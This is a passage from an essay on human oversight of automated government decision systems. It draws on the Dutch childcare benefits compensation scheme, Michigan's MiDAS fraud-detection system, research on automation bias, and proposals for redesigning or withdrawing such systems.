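| | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People who came forward | About 70,000 | October 2026 |
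| Parents recognised as victims | About 44,000 | October 2026 |
| Total budget | Nearly €12 billion | October 2026 |
| Spending so far | About €6.9 billion | End of 2025 |
| Objections waiting for a decision | 8,703 | End of 2025 |
| Court-ordered deadlines missed | 14,083 of 17,937 | End of 2025 |

Spending to the end of 2025 averaged about €158,000 per recognised parent. Parents had received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment. The difference includes other help, such as clearing debts, and the cost of running the operation.

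To pay people quickly, the government gave €30,000 to parents who passed a short first test, and then used a full assessment to determine whether they should get more. About 60% of the parents recognised after a full assessment received exactly €30,000 from this scheme, with nothing added to the quick payment.

The first test in the Dutch scheme missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. A quick test is still a good idea because it gets money to the people who pass. It should never be the final decision for those who fail, and the Dutch were right to offer them a full assessment.

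The worst delays came from disputes and from calculating each family's further losses. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the legal limit for the whole decision is normally 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension. Preparing a redacted file took an average of 91 days in 2025 and 45 days in 2026. One foundation that settles claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675 a month to meet the target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

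In March 2026 the government announced that it was moving these claims to two routes with uniform flat-rate amounts (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Flat rates overpay some people and underpay others, but a family that lost its home in 2014 may reasonably prefer an approximate sum now to an exact one in 2028. People with unusually large losses can still ask for an individual calculation.

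The agency had labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could bar them from a personal repayment plan. When one woman asked for compensation, the agency replied that it had found no such label in its systems. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that this answer was not enough. When the file contains nothing relevant, the agency must show how it searched and in which systems (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026). Any organisation reviewing its past decisions could adopt the same rule, because the people affected can't search its databases themselves.

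The harm may also extend to people who were never in the file. On the same day, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*).

Michigan moved quickly because it asked a narrow question about a known list of cases. The Dutch asked parents to come forward and then tried to value everything they had lost. A deployer could do both, first correcting every decision on its own list and then addressing the losses that are harder to value.

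### Finding the cause without making the reviewer a scapegoat

Once the decisions are being corrected, people will ask who was at fault. The reviewer is easy to blame because their name is on every file.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the state of the reactor because a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

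The EDPS likewise warns deployers against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

Investigators can avoid this by examining working conditions, including what happened to colleagues who overrode the system, before asking whether the reviewer was paying attention.

It also helps to give the same files to the reviewer's colleagues under the same conditions. If eight out of ten approve the same wrong refusal, replacing the reviewer will achieve very little. The investigators can then change one condition, for example by giving half the team twice as long per case. If each half had 100 planted errors, and the half with more time caught 75% while the other caught 50%, the difference would be far too large to put down to chance, and workload would clearly be part of the cause.

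Reviewers will talk more openly if the employer promises not to use their accounts for discipline. The promise shouldn't cover the managers who set the workload or ignored warnings, because then nobody would be held responsible for the reviewers' working conditions. It also doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time, documents and authority to review files properly but approved them without opening them.

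People can avoid responsibility by blaming a computer as easily as by blaming a reviewer. Michigan Public reports that the state agency attributed the false accusations to errors in a computer system. But averaging wages over a quarter was the agency's own practice, and it produced thousands of wrong findings in cases that staff had handled. The state did reassign the agency's head in January 2017, the Associated Press reported.

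### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair to try | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers start from the AI's answer | Ask for their own answer first | They keep correct first answers when the AI disagrees |
| Reviewers trust the AI too much | Train them on its real failures | They catch kinds of error that were not in the training |
| Each reviewer misses different errors | Add an independent second reviewer | The second person catches errors that the first missed |
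| There is too little time | Limit the number of cases per person | The catch rate rises as the caseload falls |
| Attention or skill has faded | Give reviewers regular cases without the AI | Their unaided accuracy stays high |
| Overriding is slow or risky | Simplify the procedure and protect people who use it | Overrides rise while reviewers' sensitivity stays the same |
| The rule or the data are wrong | Change the rule or the data | An independent check on real outcomes finds fewer errors |

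Most of the trials of these repairs took place in laboratories, and several are decades old.

*Requiring a first judgement* has had mixed results. In a 2021 study of 199 people by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, some participants had to answer before seeing an AI's advice about ingredients in meals, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw it immediately with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. In the heart-sound trial, however, judging first did not help. This repair seems worth trying where reviewers are good at the task unaided, but an office shouldn't assume that it works.

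*Training on failures* changes how people check. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated diagnostic aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. More checking should help, but it doesn't guarantee that people find the error, as the programmers who left hidden defects in place showed.

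*A second reviewer* may not reduce errors when both reviewers work together. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Partners who share a screen may each rely on the other, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two people deciding independently.

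The evidence for *workload limits* is indirect but encouraging. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to watch an automated monitor while steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. Participants caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed. Taking other work away from reviewers should therefore help them, but this was a simulation, and a benefit officer with fewer files must still make a difficult judgement about each one.

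Unaided practice can restore attention quickly. In another of Parasuraman's flight simulations, published in 1996 with Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, participants caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures when the automation took over again. The experiment lasted an hour and a half, which is too short to show whether regular practice preserves a radiologist's skill over ten years.

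Holding reviewers accountable for their accuracy or overall performance may also help. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for either. Employers that judge reviewers by speed create nearly the opposite incentive.

Michigan's first, simpler repair, in August 2015, was to have trained staff decide fraud cases instead of the computer alone. The state later reversed 44% of the findings that had involved an investigator, so this repair could not have been enough without a change to the wage rule.

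### Should a person still review every case?

Some breakdowns may be impractical to repair. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four small workshops in which people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. These findings come from discussions of how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

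The best reason to keep a reviewer on every case is that any file might contain information the system lacks, such as the cleaner's tenancy agreement. The law also requires human review of some decisions. But if reviewers have no time to look for that information, or no access to it, their review does little for the claimant.

#### Green: prove that the oversight works first

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the system to the staff who use it.

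Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say through a democratic review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved.

A small trial could have exposed the problem with MiDAS before it launched. If 85% of the computer's fraud findings would not stand up, a trial on 20 old cases would have produced about 17 bad ones, provided that the testers applied the law correctly. That result would have made it very hard to launch the system.

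This proposal could also keep a bad process in place, because it doesn't require the same proof from existing staff. In the earlier example, staff working alone wrongly refused 4% of requests, while the AI with its failing reviewers wrongly refused 2.3%. An agency that had to prove its reviewers effective would keep the staff-only process, even though it wrongly refuses more requests. It would be better to test whether the AI and its reviewers together do better than the current process, and to repeat the test after launch, since reviewers can get worse.

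For systems already in use, the EDPS sensibly advises deployers to treat a system as autonomous by default if people rely heavily on its recommendations. DWP would then have to ask how its model would affect claimants if staff caught none of its errors.

Green's approach fits best where people have no choice about dealing with the organisation, errors are hard to undo and nobody urgently needs the new system. Most decisions about benefits and policing meet at least the first two conditions. A hospital with a promising tool for a fatal disease has a stronger reason to start with a small, closely watched trial before the evidence is complete.

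#### Laux: institutions that expect overseers to fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux argues for overseeing AI on the same principles democracies apply to officials. Democracies don't count on officials being wise or honest, so they require reasons from officials, limit their terms, divide their powers, have them decide in groups, let courts overrule them and publish what they do.

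In a benefit office, this could mean that overseers serve fixed terms and don't report to the manager responsible for the queue. A panel would decide which types of case the AI may handle, and an outside body could overturn that decision. Unlike another training course, this arrangement still offers some protection when an overseer is tired, biased or afraid of the boss.

Adding institutions also adds cost and delay, and they can all rely on the same bad information. Dutch parents had a first test, a full assessment, an independent advisory committee and the courts, but the agency still missed nearly four out of five court-ordered deadlines. A panel also wouldn't have time to consider 12,000 recommendations a day.

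Review by a panel makes most sense for serious decisions that are few enough for several people to consider, such as whether to remove a child from a family. It can also work for high-volume systems if the panel judges the rules and error rates rather than individual cases. If an independent panel with access to legal advice had reviewed Robodebt's averaging rule, it would have had one decision to make instead of hundreds of thousands.

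#### Automated checks, with people for the exceptions

Alternatively, software could check every case and send only the doubtful ones to people. It could compare the AI's recommendation with other records, look for missing documents or run the case through a second model. For an AI agent, the software could allow searches automatically and hold payments to new accounts until a person approves them.

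This option saves wages, but a stronger reason to choose it is that errors become less rare among the cases people review. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the check flags 500 cases, including 60 of the errors. Errors then make up 12% of the cases reviewers see instead of 1%, so reviewers have good reason to be suspicious.

| | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden |
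|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Review flagged cases | 500 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The reviewer catches three times as many errors with a twentieth of the work. This assumes that flagged cases are no harder to judge than the rest, which may be too optimistic.

The other 40 errors go through without human review and are likely to have something in common. A check that uses the same data or the same rule as the AI will approve the same mistakes. Software that rechecked MiDAS's sums would have passed the averaged wages, because the error was not in the sums. The check therefore needs independent information, such as weekly pay records, and someone has to examine a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag.

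Michigan replaced its 14-year-old unemployment system on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims. Automation is reasonable for a weekly form, but an accusation of fraud should count as complex even when the data look ordinary.

Automated checks suit large numbers of similar decisions where independent data exist and mistakes can be corrected quickly. They are a bad choice where the important facts are usually outside the file, because the software can't detect that those facts are missing.

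#### Withdrawing the system

The organisation can also stop using the AI permanently. The case for withdrawal is strong when the rule behind the system is unlawful, when nobody can check the system's outputs, or when the AI and its reviewers still do worse than people alone after a serious attempt at repair. Withdrawal removes the temptation to spend years adding safeguards to a system that should never have been in use. It also frees the time staff spent on bad recommendations.

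People working without the system also make errors, and these may be harder to find without the system's records. The office may also run out of staff. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud decisions but kept using computers. Investigators there had already made thousands of wrong findings under the old wage rule.

The organisation should therefore compare the whole process with and without the AI, including the delays, before it decides. The comparison should be stricter when a mistake could leave someone without a home or harm their health. If the two processes are about equally accurate, there is a good case for choosing the one whose mistakes the claimant can more easily understand and challenge.

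If the organisation withdraws the AI, it also has to find the scores and fraud labels the system left in other databases. Otherwise staff will keep acting on them.
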